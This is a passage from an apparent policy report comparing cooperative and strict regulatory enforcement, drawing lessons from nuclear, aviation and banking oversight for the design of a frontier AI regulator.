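Bodies without formal powers can use publicity as their top sanction. Scott cites research on Britain's prisons inspectorate and National Audit Office, which first advised public bodies, then warned them, and then drew media attention to those that ignored the advice and warnings. AISI could try this with AI developers, at some risk of losing the access they voluntarily give it. CAISI lost the option when the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

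Lawyers object that responsive regulation treats identical breaches differently. If a regulator fined one developer for a late report but only spoke to another, the fined developer would suspect favouritism, and given American politics in 2026, it might be right. Scott answers that regulators should publish their enforcement policies and the actions they take under them, as British agencies have promised to do since 1998. A developer could then check whether its competitor had cooperated more.

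Secrecy is a harder problem because tripartism gives every member of the group access to what the regulator knows, so that members can judge their representative. In frontier AI, some of that information could help a criminal attack a hospital or a competitor copy a model. *Tripartism* comes closest to answering this when it allows the parties to hold private discussions, provided they later make any agreement public. This protects frank conversation, but it doesn't solve the problem of information that is too dangerous for most members ever to see.

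The group could restrict access to the sensitive information. In the example, two vetted staff could read the technical file, while ordinary members saw only the dates, the promises and whether the developer had kept them. Members could then see that the official had repeatedly granted extensions, but they could not tell whether their representatives had accepted a technically worthless fix. They would have to trust their representatives more than Ayres and Braithwaite intended.

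Employees know many of their company's secrets. Braithwaite (2005) suggests letting whistleblowers prosecute their own companies and keep 25% of the penalty. An engineer who had watched managers delay reporting an incident for three weeks could then bring a case if the regulator would not. The reward would have to depend on the engineer raising the matter promptly, or the engineer might gain by waiting for the penalty to grow.

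## Does cooperative enforcement get better results than strict enforcement?

The case for cooperation has rested mostly on theory, and field studies support only part of it. Firms generally behave better when a regulator inspects them and can punish them, and often do badly when it only advises and negotiates. It is much less certain whether cooperation improves on inspections and penalties alone. When Carrigan and Harrington reviewed the research in 2015, they found little consensus.

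### Why simple comparisons mislead

Regulators tend to be gentler with firms they already trust, so in a simple comparison of gentle and strict enforcement, good habits the firms already had will look like results of gentle enforcement.

Suppose a regulator oversees 100 careful plants, which have 2 injuries a year each, and 100 careless ones, which have 10 each. Suppose also that the style of enforcement does not affect injury rates in either group, but that inspectors usually recognise careful plants and treat them gently.

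| Treatment | Careful plants | Careless plants | Average injuries per plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 80 | 20 | 3.6 |
| Strict | 20 | 80 | 8.4 |

The plants that inspectors treat gently have 57% fewer injuries, although gentleness has prevented none.

Some of the most impressive figures for cooperation may reflect which companies took part rather than how they were regulated. In the United States, OSHA's Voluntary Protection Program exempts some employers from routine workplace safety inspections. In 1996, OSHA reported that injury rates at these companies were 45% below their industry's average. But only employers with outstanding safety records could join, according to *Competing Visions* (Rechtschaffen 2000), a review that favours deterrence.

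The bias can also run the other way. Carrigan and Harrington cite research finding that environmental inspectors visited American steel plants less often if the plants had a good record or were likely to close for financial reasons. Leniency towards struggling plants could make gentle enforcement look worse than it is. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that estimates of what inspections achieve can be highly inaccurate even when researchers match similar workplaces or adjust statistically for their differences.

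### Inspections chosen at random

Random selection removes much of this problem. California's workplace safety agency randomly selects some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected this way with 409 similar ones that the agency had not inspected. The study used data from 1996 to 2006 and measured success by injuries and the cost of workers' compensation claims.

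After a random inspection, injuries fell by about 9.5% and compensation costs by 26%. Levine and his colleagues found no effect on sales, employment, credit ratings or the firms' survival. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, but that claim goes well beyond what evidence from 409 workplaces in one state can establish.

The study was not quite an experiment, because the researchers did not have the agency's list of eligible workplaces and had to build their own comparison group. That group may have included workplaces that the agency had selected but its inspectors chose to skip. The US Department of Labor's review of the study therefore rates the evidence as moderate. It also notes that the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

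Levine and his colleagues compared inspection with no inspection, so they did not test whether inspectors should be friendly or strict. But their results count against the idea that safety inspections mainly burden firms.

Scholz and Gray, in *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, studied OSHA inspections between 1979 and 1985 and predicted that 10% more inspections with penalties would reduce accidents by 2%. The size of the penalty had little effect. Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, suggests that inspections work by drawing busy managers' attention to dangers they had overlooked, rather than by making firms fear large fines. Once managers know about a danger, they want to avoid an accident, which would cost much more than OSHA's usual fine.

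### What happens when regulators cooperate?

The most direct support for cooperation comes from Scholz's *Cooperative Regulatory Enforcement and the Politics of Administrative Effectiveness* (1991). He compared OSHA enforcement across American states and found that it reduced injuries more where enforcers were cooperative. In his 1997 account of this result, cooperative enforcers punished less often than others but more heavily when they did. This strategy resembles tit-for-tat, so the study doesn't support leniency towards everyone.

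Scholz measured success by how much enforcement reduced injuries, so a state did not score well just because its workplaces were already safe. Selection could still have affected the result. A state where most employers follow the rules has less to punish, and those employers may also respond better to any inspection.

Morantz's *Construction Site Regulation and OSHA Decentralization* found evidence in favor of strict enforcement. Some states run their own workplace safety inspections, while federal officials inspect in the others. State inspectors seemed to enforce construction rules less strictly than federal inspectors, and repeat inspections reduced later violations only under federal enforcement.

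In the early 1980s, California stopped routine inspections at some large construction sites and let joint committees of managers and workers oversee safety, with a state official to advise them. According to Rechtschaffen, accident rates were significantly lower than at comparable sites, including other projects by the same companies. The comparison within companies makes it less likely that the difference merely reflects firms' good attitudes, though the programme may still have attracted the best-run sites. The programme also gave workers a part in enforcement, as Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism would.

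*Is cooperation the answer?* (Harrison, 1995) compared pulp and paper mills in Canada and the United States. The two countries had similar pollution rules, but Canadian officials preferred to negotiate, while American officials were more willing to prosecute. Harrison treated each country's general approach as its enforcement style and measured success by the share of mills that met their pollution limits. About 69% of Canadian mills met the limit on waste that uses up oxygen in the water, compared with 86% to 98% of American mills. For suspended solids, the figures were 59% in Canada and an estimated 92% in the United States.

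Because Harrison compared whole countries, her result does not depend on which mills an inspector chose to trust. But Carrigan and Harrington note that differences in mill size and the quality of self-reported data may explain part of the gap between the countries. They also point out that Canadian regulators rarely punished violations. Harrison's comparison therefore tests the cooperative base of the enforcement pyramid without the sanctions above it.

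Evidence from within British Columbia supports the same conclusion. Rechtschaffen describes a Canadian government study of three forest industries, which barely changed their discharges while compliance was voluntary and cut them sharply once enforcement began. The same study found 60% compliance in industrial sectors that relied on voluntary measures or self-monitoring, and 94% in those that faced federal enforcement. The sectors may have differed in other ways, so the change over time in the forest industries is stronger evidence.

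Industry programmes without government enforcement have a similar weakness. Through a trade association programme called Responsible Care, American chemical companies promised to follow common environmental and safety codes. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared how quickly members and other chemical companies improved on toxic emissions. Members improved no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly. Companies did not join at random, but members tended to be heavier polluters, which should have had more room to improve. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself effectively without explicit sanctions.

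### Do cooperative relationships make firms check themselves?

Earnhart and Glicksman (2015), in *Coercive vs. cooperative enforcement*, studied individual relationships between regulators and American chemical plants. They identified 1,003 plants with permits to discharge wastewater, received mostly complete surveys from 267 and analysed 215. They measured success by how often a plant audited its own compliance with the wastewater rules between 1999 and 2001.

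They measured cooperation by giving each plant one point for each of seven conditions:

- the plant called the relationship generally cooperative;
- it said that the regulator always treated it fairly;
- it usually dealt with the same official;
- it had not asked the official's supervisor to settle a disagreement;
- it had not asked an elected politician for help;
- it dealt with a state agency instead of a federal one;
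- it would always be likely to admit an inspector who arrived unannounced.

In the model that best fits the data, each extra point of cooperation was associated with about 24% more audits. Plants with more cooperative relationships therefore seem to have looked harder for their own violations. Other research by Earnhart has linked more frequent audits to better compliance with discharge limits, so the extra audits probably matter for pollution too.

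Hardly any plants in the study had a hostile regulator, so it compares very cooperative relationships with fairly cooperative ones. About 97% reported a generally cooperative relationship, and only 2% scored three points or fewer. Some of the points also reflect the plant's behaviour as much as the regulator's. A well-run plant may both welcome surprise inspections and audit itself often, whatever its regulator is like.

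Earnhart and Glicksman tested for this kind of bias using factors that should affect the relationship but not the audits directly, such as how long the state had run the permit programme. They found no evidence of bias, but with only 215 plants the test could have missed it.

Raff and Earnhart (2018), in *Effect of Cooperative Enforcement Strategies on Wastewater Management*, found that greater cooperation made more severe forms of enforcement less effective, whereas Scholz had earlier found that cooperation made enforcement more effective. The findings may differ because the studies counted different things as cooperation, since Scholz's cooperative enforcers punished heavily when they punished at all. Glicksman and Earnhart, in *The Relative Efficacy of Coercive and Cooperative Enforcement Approaches*, cite a 2013 press investigation that found OSHA officials cutting fines in the hope of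 winning a company's cooperation. By doing so, the officials may have lost the leverage that Scholz thought cooperation needed.

### A regulator can be strict and civil

Earnhart and Glicksman's survey of chemical plants suggests that regulators don't fall on a single scale from cooperative to strict. The survey used seven measures, and only six of the 21 possible pairs had a clear positive correlation. The strongest was 0.35, where 1 would mean that the two measures always moved together. For example, a respondent could call the regulator cooperative and still say that it was sometimes unfair.

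Different aspects of a good relationship with a regulator can have opposite effects. In Earnhart and Glicksman's *Extent of Cooperative Enforcement* (2015), plants audited themselves more often if they had a stable, high-quality relationship with the regulator, but less often if they considered it completely fair. Perhaps managers who expect fair treatment feel less need to prepare for trouble.

Carrigan and Harrington describe research on Danish farm inspectors that distinguishes formality from coercion, the willingness to threaten penalties. A regulator's manner is also separate from how much it requires. Suppose one inspector sends stiff letters and fines a factory $500 for a missing signature, but never tests its wastewater. Another chats with the engineers, suggests a cheaper repair and refuses to let the factory restart until its wastewater is clean. The second inspector protects the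 river, even though the first looks stricter.

The best approach can also depend on the rule. Researchers studying building sites in North Carolina found that cooperation worked better for a rule that required builders to keep all loose soil on the site by whatever method they chose. More frequent and longer inspections mattered most for getting builders to install and maintain the expensive controls in their approved plans. An AI regulator might likewise discuss with a developer how to secure a model, but check strictly that the developer had paid for the security it promised.

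### What could carry over to frontier AI?

Scholz's point about managers' attention probably carries over best, because it does not depend on having many firms. He thinks managers are especially likely to miss signs of rare but severe accidents, and that outside checks can catch errors that a company's own checks miss. A frontier developer rushing to release a model could easily overlook such signs. But the argument assumes managers will fix a problem once they know about it. They might not if the repair would delay a valuable model, so an inspector would need more than the power to point out the problem.

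Voluntary compliance had weak results in Canada and in Responsible Care, and those results also seem relevant to AI, at least where safety is expensive. AI developers have voluntarily given CAISI and AISI access to their models, but these studies give little reason to expect developers to accept costly safeguards without being required to. A developer may care more about its reputation than a paper mill does, but it also has more to gain from beating a competitor.

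Advice alone is less promising for AI than for many other industries. Carrigan and Harrington describe a study of America's hazardous waste programme in which help with compliance reduced violations at smaller facilities but not at those producing the most waste. Frontier developers are also large, and they know their own models well. Officials could still give them information they lack, such as intelligence about foreign hackers.

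Findings about how punishing one firm deters others depend more on having many firms. In research on American pulp and paper mills, one additional fine reduced the probability of a violation statewide by 64% the following year. An AI regulator would have only a handful of other companies to deter, though they would at least hear about the fine. In other industries, by contrast, a survey of 233 companies found that employees generally underestimated how often regulators imposed penalties and how large they were.

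It is also hard to tell whether any approach is working when catastrophic failures are rare. If each of six developers had a 2% chance of a catastrophic failure in any year, one would happen about every eight years on average. If a new style of enforcement halved the risk, one would happen about every 17 years, and the regulator would need many decades of data to be confident that the risk had fallen.

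It could count smaller incidents instead, but better enforcement may lead developers to report more of them. Paper mills, for example, reported their discharges more often after inspections. Safety might therefore seem to decline under a regulator that had earned developers' trust.

An AI regulator could avoid some of these problems by choosing at random which of a developer's safety claims to check. If it checked ten claims from each of six developers every three months, it would have 240 results a year. After changing its enforcement style, it could see whether claims became more accurate without waiting for a disaster. But with only six developers to compare, it could easily mistake the effect of a change at one of them, such as a new head of safety, for an effect of its new style.

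## What happened to the regulators of nuclear power, aviation and banking?

Older industries can show how a regulator's design holds up over time. There are few cases and nobody can rerun them with a different design, but each lasted for decades, long enough to see how accidents, scandals and changes of government affected the regulator.

### One agency to promote and police nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to American companies. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to keep making weapons, promote civilian reactors and protect the public from them. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, Walker (2000) calls these duties inseparable and incompatible in many respects. Officials knew that an accident could ruin the young industry, but they worried that heavy regulation would scare companies away.

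In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type engineers understood much less well than ordinary designs, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported privately that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. The AEC granted the construction permit anyway. According to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), the agency's chairman had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking. Some of the reactor's fuel later melted, though no radiation escaped.

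The AEC's promotional role also made people distrust its safety work. In 1971, after experiments raised doubts about emergency cooling systems, the AEC rushed out interim standards to avoid licensing delays. It then held 135 days of hearings, which revealed that its own experts disagreed about those standards. The NRC's official history argues that such disputes hid the strict requirements that AEC staff had imposed despite companies' protests.

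A new chairman, James Schlesinger, told industry leaders that October not to expect the AEC to fight their battles. He wanted it to act mainly as a referee, but the speech did not restore public trust. In 1974 Congress split the AEC. It moved the promotion of nuclear power to a new energy research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, and gave safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC, both supporters and critics of nuclear power favoured the split. Critics wanted an independent regulator, while President Nixon hoped for faster licensing.

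After the split, officials responsible for promoting reactors could no longer overrule the safety staff. But many of the same people did the work, and they kept many of their habits. In March 1979, about half the core of a reactor melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook survived in important NRC offices just below the top. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had gathered the information and passed it on.

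Separating the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion removed one obvious route to capture. It also left the NRC with no responsibility for the industry's growth, so people who wanted more reactors could come to see it only as an obstacle.

Some AI overseers now combine promotion with oversight. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, and the EU AI Office both encourages the use of AI and enforces the AI Act. Separating the two roles would probably help them less than it helped the NRC. The American government had built reactors and employed many of the leading experts, so when Congress separated the roles, the NRC could draw on knowledge the government already had. Governments do not build frontier AI models, so an AI regulator with no promotional duties would still depend on developers for much of what it knew.

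### Nuclear companies inspect one another

Within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities created their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, was the first in-depth account of INPO and found self-regulation surprisingly successful. The title refers to the industry's belief that a serious accident at any one plant could close all the others. Well-run utilities therefore had a strong interest in how safely the worst one operated.

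Every year or two, an INPO team of around 20 people, some of them engineers on loan from other utilities, spent about two weeks at each plant. They watched operators and maintenance crews at work and compared what they saw with the industry's best practice, a higher standard than the legal minimum. They then discussed any problems they found with the plant's managers, and INPO rated the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

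The public did not see the ratings, but at a closed annual meeting INPO's president showed the chief executives how each company had done, by name. An executive with a poor rating had to sit among people who knew that his plant endangered theirs. The industry's mutual insurer also considered the ratings when it set premiums.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the strength and limits of this pressure. INPO had criticised the plant for years, with little effect on its managers. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's board a scathing letter about its management, and the chief executive soon retired. Few regulators could have had so much influence over a company's leadership. But INPO succeeded only after the NRC had closed the plant, and Rees thought that INPO's authority rested partly on the possibility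 that the NRC would step in. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no comparable threat behind it, and King and Lenox found that it did not speed up its members' improvement.

American nuclear plants became much more reliable in this period. According to Longstreth and colleagues, they ran just over 60% of the time in the 1980s and more than 90% of the time by about 2000. The improvement was not all due to INPO, because the NRC had also tightened its rules.

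Secrecy made INPO's frank criticism possible, but it also made it hard for outsiders to tell whether the NRC relied on INPO too much. *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) describes how the industry resisted government inspection of its management practices, and how the NRC deferred to INPO in the mid-1980s. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO's reports on plant incidents from a campaign group, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and in confidence.

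Frontier developers' fates are partly linked, since a catastrophe at one would probably bring restrictions on them all. But most utilities in the 1980s had their own territories, so an engineer on loan to another company gave away little of commercial value, whereas an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see a direct competitor's secrets. Competition would make a peer body harder to start, though it need not destroy one that already exists. INPO survived the deregulation of many electricity markets, and it helped to prepare the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). INPO could also draw on veterans of the US Navy's reactor programme, who had firm ideas about how to run a reactor, while nobody has comparable experience of running frontier AI safely.

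### How the NRC lost its political support

The NRC became much stricter after Three Mile Island. It stationed at least two resident inspectors at every plant and issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. In 1994 the consultancy Towers Perrin reported that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. In its survey, 41% of plant employees said that the NRC had retaliated when they refused a request. Several utilities had paid for this study, but the NRC's own inspector general found the next year that inspectors had no clear idea how to focus on the most serious risks. In *Near Death*, a talk on the period, the NRC historian Wellock sums up the relationship as "We don't trust you. You don't trust us".

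Other critics thought the NRC was too soft. POGO cites a 1993 inspector general's report in which NRC inspectors complained that others had discouraged them from finding violations. In 1997 Congress's auditors criticized the agency for tolerating declining performance at some plants. Longstreth and colleagues write that the NRC looked "both captured and capricious" to Congress. Both criticisms can be correct if an agency focuses on minor violations and misses major ones.

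In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it based its rules on risk and on how plants performed. The agency suspended its system for assessing plants, consulted the industry and tried out a replacement at eight reactors. Since 2000 that replacement, the Reactor Oversight Process, has graded each problem by its importance to safety, and the NRC responds more heavily to worse grades. This is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. The industry praised the new process, and so did a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry. So entrenched opposition can end, though here it took a threat to the regulator's survival.

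Better relations did not guarantee that the NRC would be firm. In late 2001 its staff suspected cracks in the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run for several more weeks. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown in large part to spare the owner expense.

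Politicians who wanted more reactors remained dissatisfied. The NRC had survived attempts to dismantle it in the early 1980s (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025), but their later campaign went further. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, passed by large majorities of both parties, required the NRC to say in its mission statement that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that accused the agency of "throttling nuclear power development". It gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025).

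The order's main evidence was that between 1954 and 1978 the United States had authorised 133 reactors that were eventually completed, and only a fraction of that number afterwards. The NRC was at most partly to blame. Reactor orders had slowed before Three Mile Island. A revival in the 2000s brought applications for 28 new reactors, but it collapsed as recession slowed growth in demand and shale gas became cheap. But changing requirements did cause delay. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence, and the second took 13.

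The administration also changed who ran the agency. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, the first time a president had removed a sitting NRC commissioner. The Supreme Court has since affirmed the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026) reports that more than 500 of about 2,800 staff left in 2025, including many senior technical experts. Three of the five current commissioners have worked in the nuclear industry, compared with about one in five historically. The chairman, Ho Nieh, has promised that the NRC "will not be an impediment to nuclear deployment". He spent more than 20 years on the agency's staff and denies that his approach compromises safety.

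By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is not clearly capture. *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*, from the trade association NEI, confirms that the industry had urged the NRC to modernise for decades, which is evidence of intent. But an elected Congress also wanted change, and the public may benefit if the burden of the old rules outweighed the protection they gave. The NRC finished a new licensing rule in March 2026, 21 months early, but any harm to safety could take many years to appear. Longstreth and colleagues want more reactors built, yet they warn that sweeping reform could weaken public confidence and slow licensing while everyone learns the new system.

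The administration has also partly reversed the 1974 split. It directed the Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power, to authorise trial reactors before any NRC review. The executive order also calls for faster NRC licensing of designs that the Energy Department or the Pentagon has approved, although their approval alone does not secure a licence.

The NRC's status as an independent commission kept it at some distance from presidents for decades, but could not protect it once both parties in Congress thought it too slow. An AI regulator with the power to withhold approval might face the same backlash much sooner, because an AI developer could lose its lead in a few months, whereas a utility could wait years for a licence without losing its customers to another reactor. However, frontier AI lacks the decades of safe operation that the NRC's critics could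 point to when they argued for lighter rules.

### Boeing's employees check Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers to appoint some of their own employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 of these delegates, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, or about one for every 33 delegates.

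The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS acted on a reading from a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

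The most detailed congressional account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest a discount of $1m per plane if its pilots needed it. This gave Boeing a strong reason to play down MCAS, and it persuaded the FAA to let it leave the system out of the pilots' manual. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS fault and described the result as catastrophic. Some delegates knew about this test but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of delegates who responded reported potential undue pressure.

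The committee's investigators blamed "regulatory capture" at the FAA. Democratic staff wrote the report, and committee Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Some of the evidence shows that Boeing misled the FAA, which does not by itself show capture. The cases where FAA managers overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected are better evidence of it. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

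Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the plane had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as proof that the system itself was flawed. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act:

- the FAA must approve each new delegate whom a manufacturer selects;
- it may not delegate checks on critical design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react;
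- manufacturers must tell it about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot;
- managers who interfere with delegates can face civil penalties.

Boeing's factory problems continued after the law passed. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight, and the FAA capped production and sent in more inspectors. In 2019 the agency had stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and it returned part of that authority in September 2025. A regulator that can withdraw delegated powers gradually has a useful sanction between a warning and closure.

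Delegation gives a regulator expertise it could not afford to hire and avoids many disputes over routine work, but the people doing the checks depend on the company for their pay and promotion. This would be riskier for an AI regulator because AI has few settled standards for a delegate to apply. The FAA had detailed technical standards, and its engineers could in principle repeat a delegate's work, though they seldom had time. The FAA and other regulators could also ground the MAX worldwide, whereas nobody can recall an AI model once copies are circulating.

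### NASA collects pilots' mistakes

Aviation also has a scheme that gets people to report their own errors. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had almost made the same mistake at the same place. They reported it to their company, which warned only its own pilots.

The FAA began collecting such reports itself in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over the work the following year. The FAA pays for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have sent it more than two million reports.

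A pilot who makes a mistake sends NASA a report with her name on it. An analyst may phone her for details. NASA then removes the details that identify her, returns the slip with her name as proof that she reported, and adds the anonymous report to a public database. If the danger seems urgent, NASA also alerts the FAA. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

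The FAA can still discover a violation in some other way. It will record the violation but waive the penalty if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unfit for the job;
- the FAA has not found that person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that she reported to NASA within ten days.

This protection can make it much more likely that someone reports a danger before it causes a crash. Suppose ten crews make the same dangerous mistake. If fear of punishment gives each crew only a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 40%. If protection raises each crew's chance to 50%, the chance of at least one report is 99.9%.

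The scheme reduces hostility without bringing the regulator closer to the airlines, which few of the other designs do. Its weakness is that NASA cannot make anyone act. After the first MAX crash, pilots used the scheme to complain about the plane, and one called the flight manual inadequate. The FAA did not ground the MAX until after the second crash.

An AI version would have fewer separate chances to learn of a danger. If only two developers encounter a problem and each has a 50% chance of reporting it, the chance that the overseer hears of it falls to 75%. Reports from individual employees would help, but a pilot's main fear is losing her licence, which the FAA can promise not to take away. An AI engineer has no licence and is more likely to fear for her job or her shares, so she would need protection from her employer. Removing her name from a report might not hide her identity either,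 because a description of the model could identify the company and perhaps the team.

### Examiners who work inside banks

The largest American banks have government examiners working full time on their premises. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York oversees several of these banks, including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. Resident examiners can attend meetings, read internal reports and notice changes long before a visiting examiner would. Statistical studies of bank examiners mostly compare supervisors who visit banks rather than those who work in them full time.

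After the financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, why its examiners had not done more to prevent it. Beim interviewed staff and reported confidentially in 2009 that they were afraid to contradict their superiors and that the search for consensus weakened their findings. Examiners also deferred to the banks they oversaw because they relied on bankers' goodwill for information. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in". Beim advised the New York Fed to hire outspoken experts and encourage dissent.

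Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, was one of the specialists the New York Fed hired in 2011. It assigned her to Goldman Sachs, where she concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She says her superiors pressed her to change this finding and that the Fed fired her in May 2012 because she refused. The Fed denied this and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. Goldman said it did have a policy. A judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014 because the guidance she accused Goldman of breaching was not a law or regulation that the whistleblower statute covered. The judge did not decide whose account was right.

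Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in 2014. On the recordings, examiners discussed a deal in which Goldman took a fee to hold shares temporarily for the Spanish bank Santander, helping it meet its capital requirements. The senior Fed official at Goldman called the deal "legal but shady". The examiners questioned Goldman politely about it, and afterwards one of them suggested assuring the bank that their curiosity was not necessarily criticism.

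The recordings show officials worrying about offending Goldman over information the law already entitled them to. The officials had reason to worry even without a job offer, because they knew Goldman could make their work easy or tedious. This fits Makkai and Braithwaite's view of capture as a product of the situation. The recordings don't prove that the Fed fired Segarra for her findings.

The Federal Reserve has since rotated examiners between banks and moved more decisions about the largest ones to Washington. These changes also have drawbacks. In 2012 JPMorgan lost more than $6bn on trades by one unit. The Fed's inspector general found that the New York Fed had planned to examine that unit years earlier but never did, and that it had lost valuable knowledge of the bank when it reorganised its supervisors in 2011.

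Resident examiners get a regulator much of the information it needs, and they make the two sides less likely to deal with each other only through lawyers. But they work every day among the people they are supposed to challenge, and their own agency may be slow to support them. Embedded evaluators at AI companies would face the same social pressure with weaker protection. A bank has to admit its examiners and may not refuse them information, but a developer that invited an evaluator in could ask for someone more agreeable next time. Bank examiners can also compare one bank's accounts with those of many others, while an evaluator who had seen inside only one AI company might not know which of its habits were unusual.

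## Should frontier AI be overseen by a state agency, an industry body or licensed private bodies?

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a government agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to oversee frontier AI. In July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that the industry would mostly fund, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

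A third, older idea is for the government to license several private bodies and have each developer choose one to oversee it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this a regulatory market. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has worked in the Trump White House, prefers a voluntary version that gives certified companies some protection from lawsuits.

The arrangements in the United States that autumn were weaker than any of these. Three companies planned their own standards body, and six signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

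| Design | Who writes the standards | Who pays | Who can block a release | How it would probably fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency on the FAA model (Amodei) | Officials | Taxpayers, perhaps with industry fees | The agency | It falls behind the technology, leans on company staff or becomes a political target |
| Body on the FINRA model (Hassabis) | The body, at first in consultation with developers | Mostly the industry | Nobody at first; the body, if testing becomes compulsory | It goes easy on its funders, or testing never becomes compulsory |
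| Regulatory market (Hadfield and Clark) | Government sets the goals; licensed bodies choose the methods | Developers, through fees | A licensed body, if the law gives it that power | Licensed bodies compete by being lenient |
| Optional certification (Ball) | Licensed private bodies | Developers, through fees | Nobody | Companies get legal protection in return for weak safeguards |
| The companies' own body | The body, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are setting up | Probably its members | Nobody, on the plans known so far | A member ignores it and nothing happens |
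| White House accord | Each company, within four broad commitments | Each company | Nobody | Companies comply on paper |

### A government agency

An agency on the FAA model would write safety standards, check each new model against them and block the release of any that failed. No public body in the United States, Britain or the EU had that power over AI in December 2026. The main attraction of such an agency is that the officials who block a release do not depend on the companies' money.

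A state agency's inspector might depend on developers' staff, as the FAA depended on Boeing's. A tester at the industry body Hassabis proposed would at least work for an organisation that several developers fund jointly. If Congress underfunded an FAA for AI, the people who check a developer's models could be closer to that developer than an industry body's testers would be.

A state agency would also have difficulty keeping pace with AI companies. Aviation built up its technical standards over decades, but AI companies now produce new generations of models within weeks, according to David Robinson, who helped lead safety work at OpenAI until he resigned. Agencies usually need months or years to change a regulation. Congress could put broad duties in the law and let the agency revise its tests as it learned, but that would give officials the kind of discretion that the Commerce Department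 used against Anthropic.

An agency that can withhold approval will also make enemies. The political backlash that weakened the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took decades to build, but a campaign against an AI agency might start in its first year.

Amodei's proposal is a fairly credible sign that at least one developer would cooperate, because Anthropic would itself have to wait for approval. Stigler would have added that established companies can afford an approval process more easily than newcomers. An agency could reduce this advantage by exempting companies whose models are well behind the frontier.

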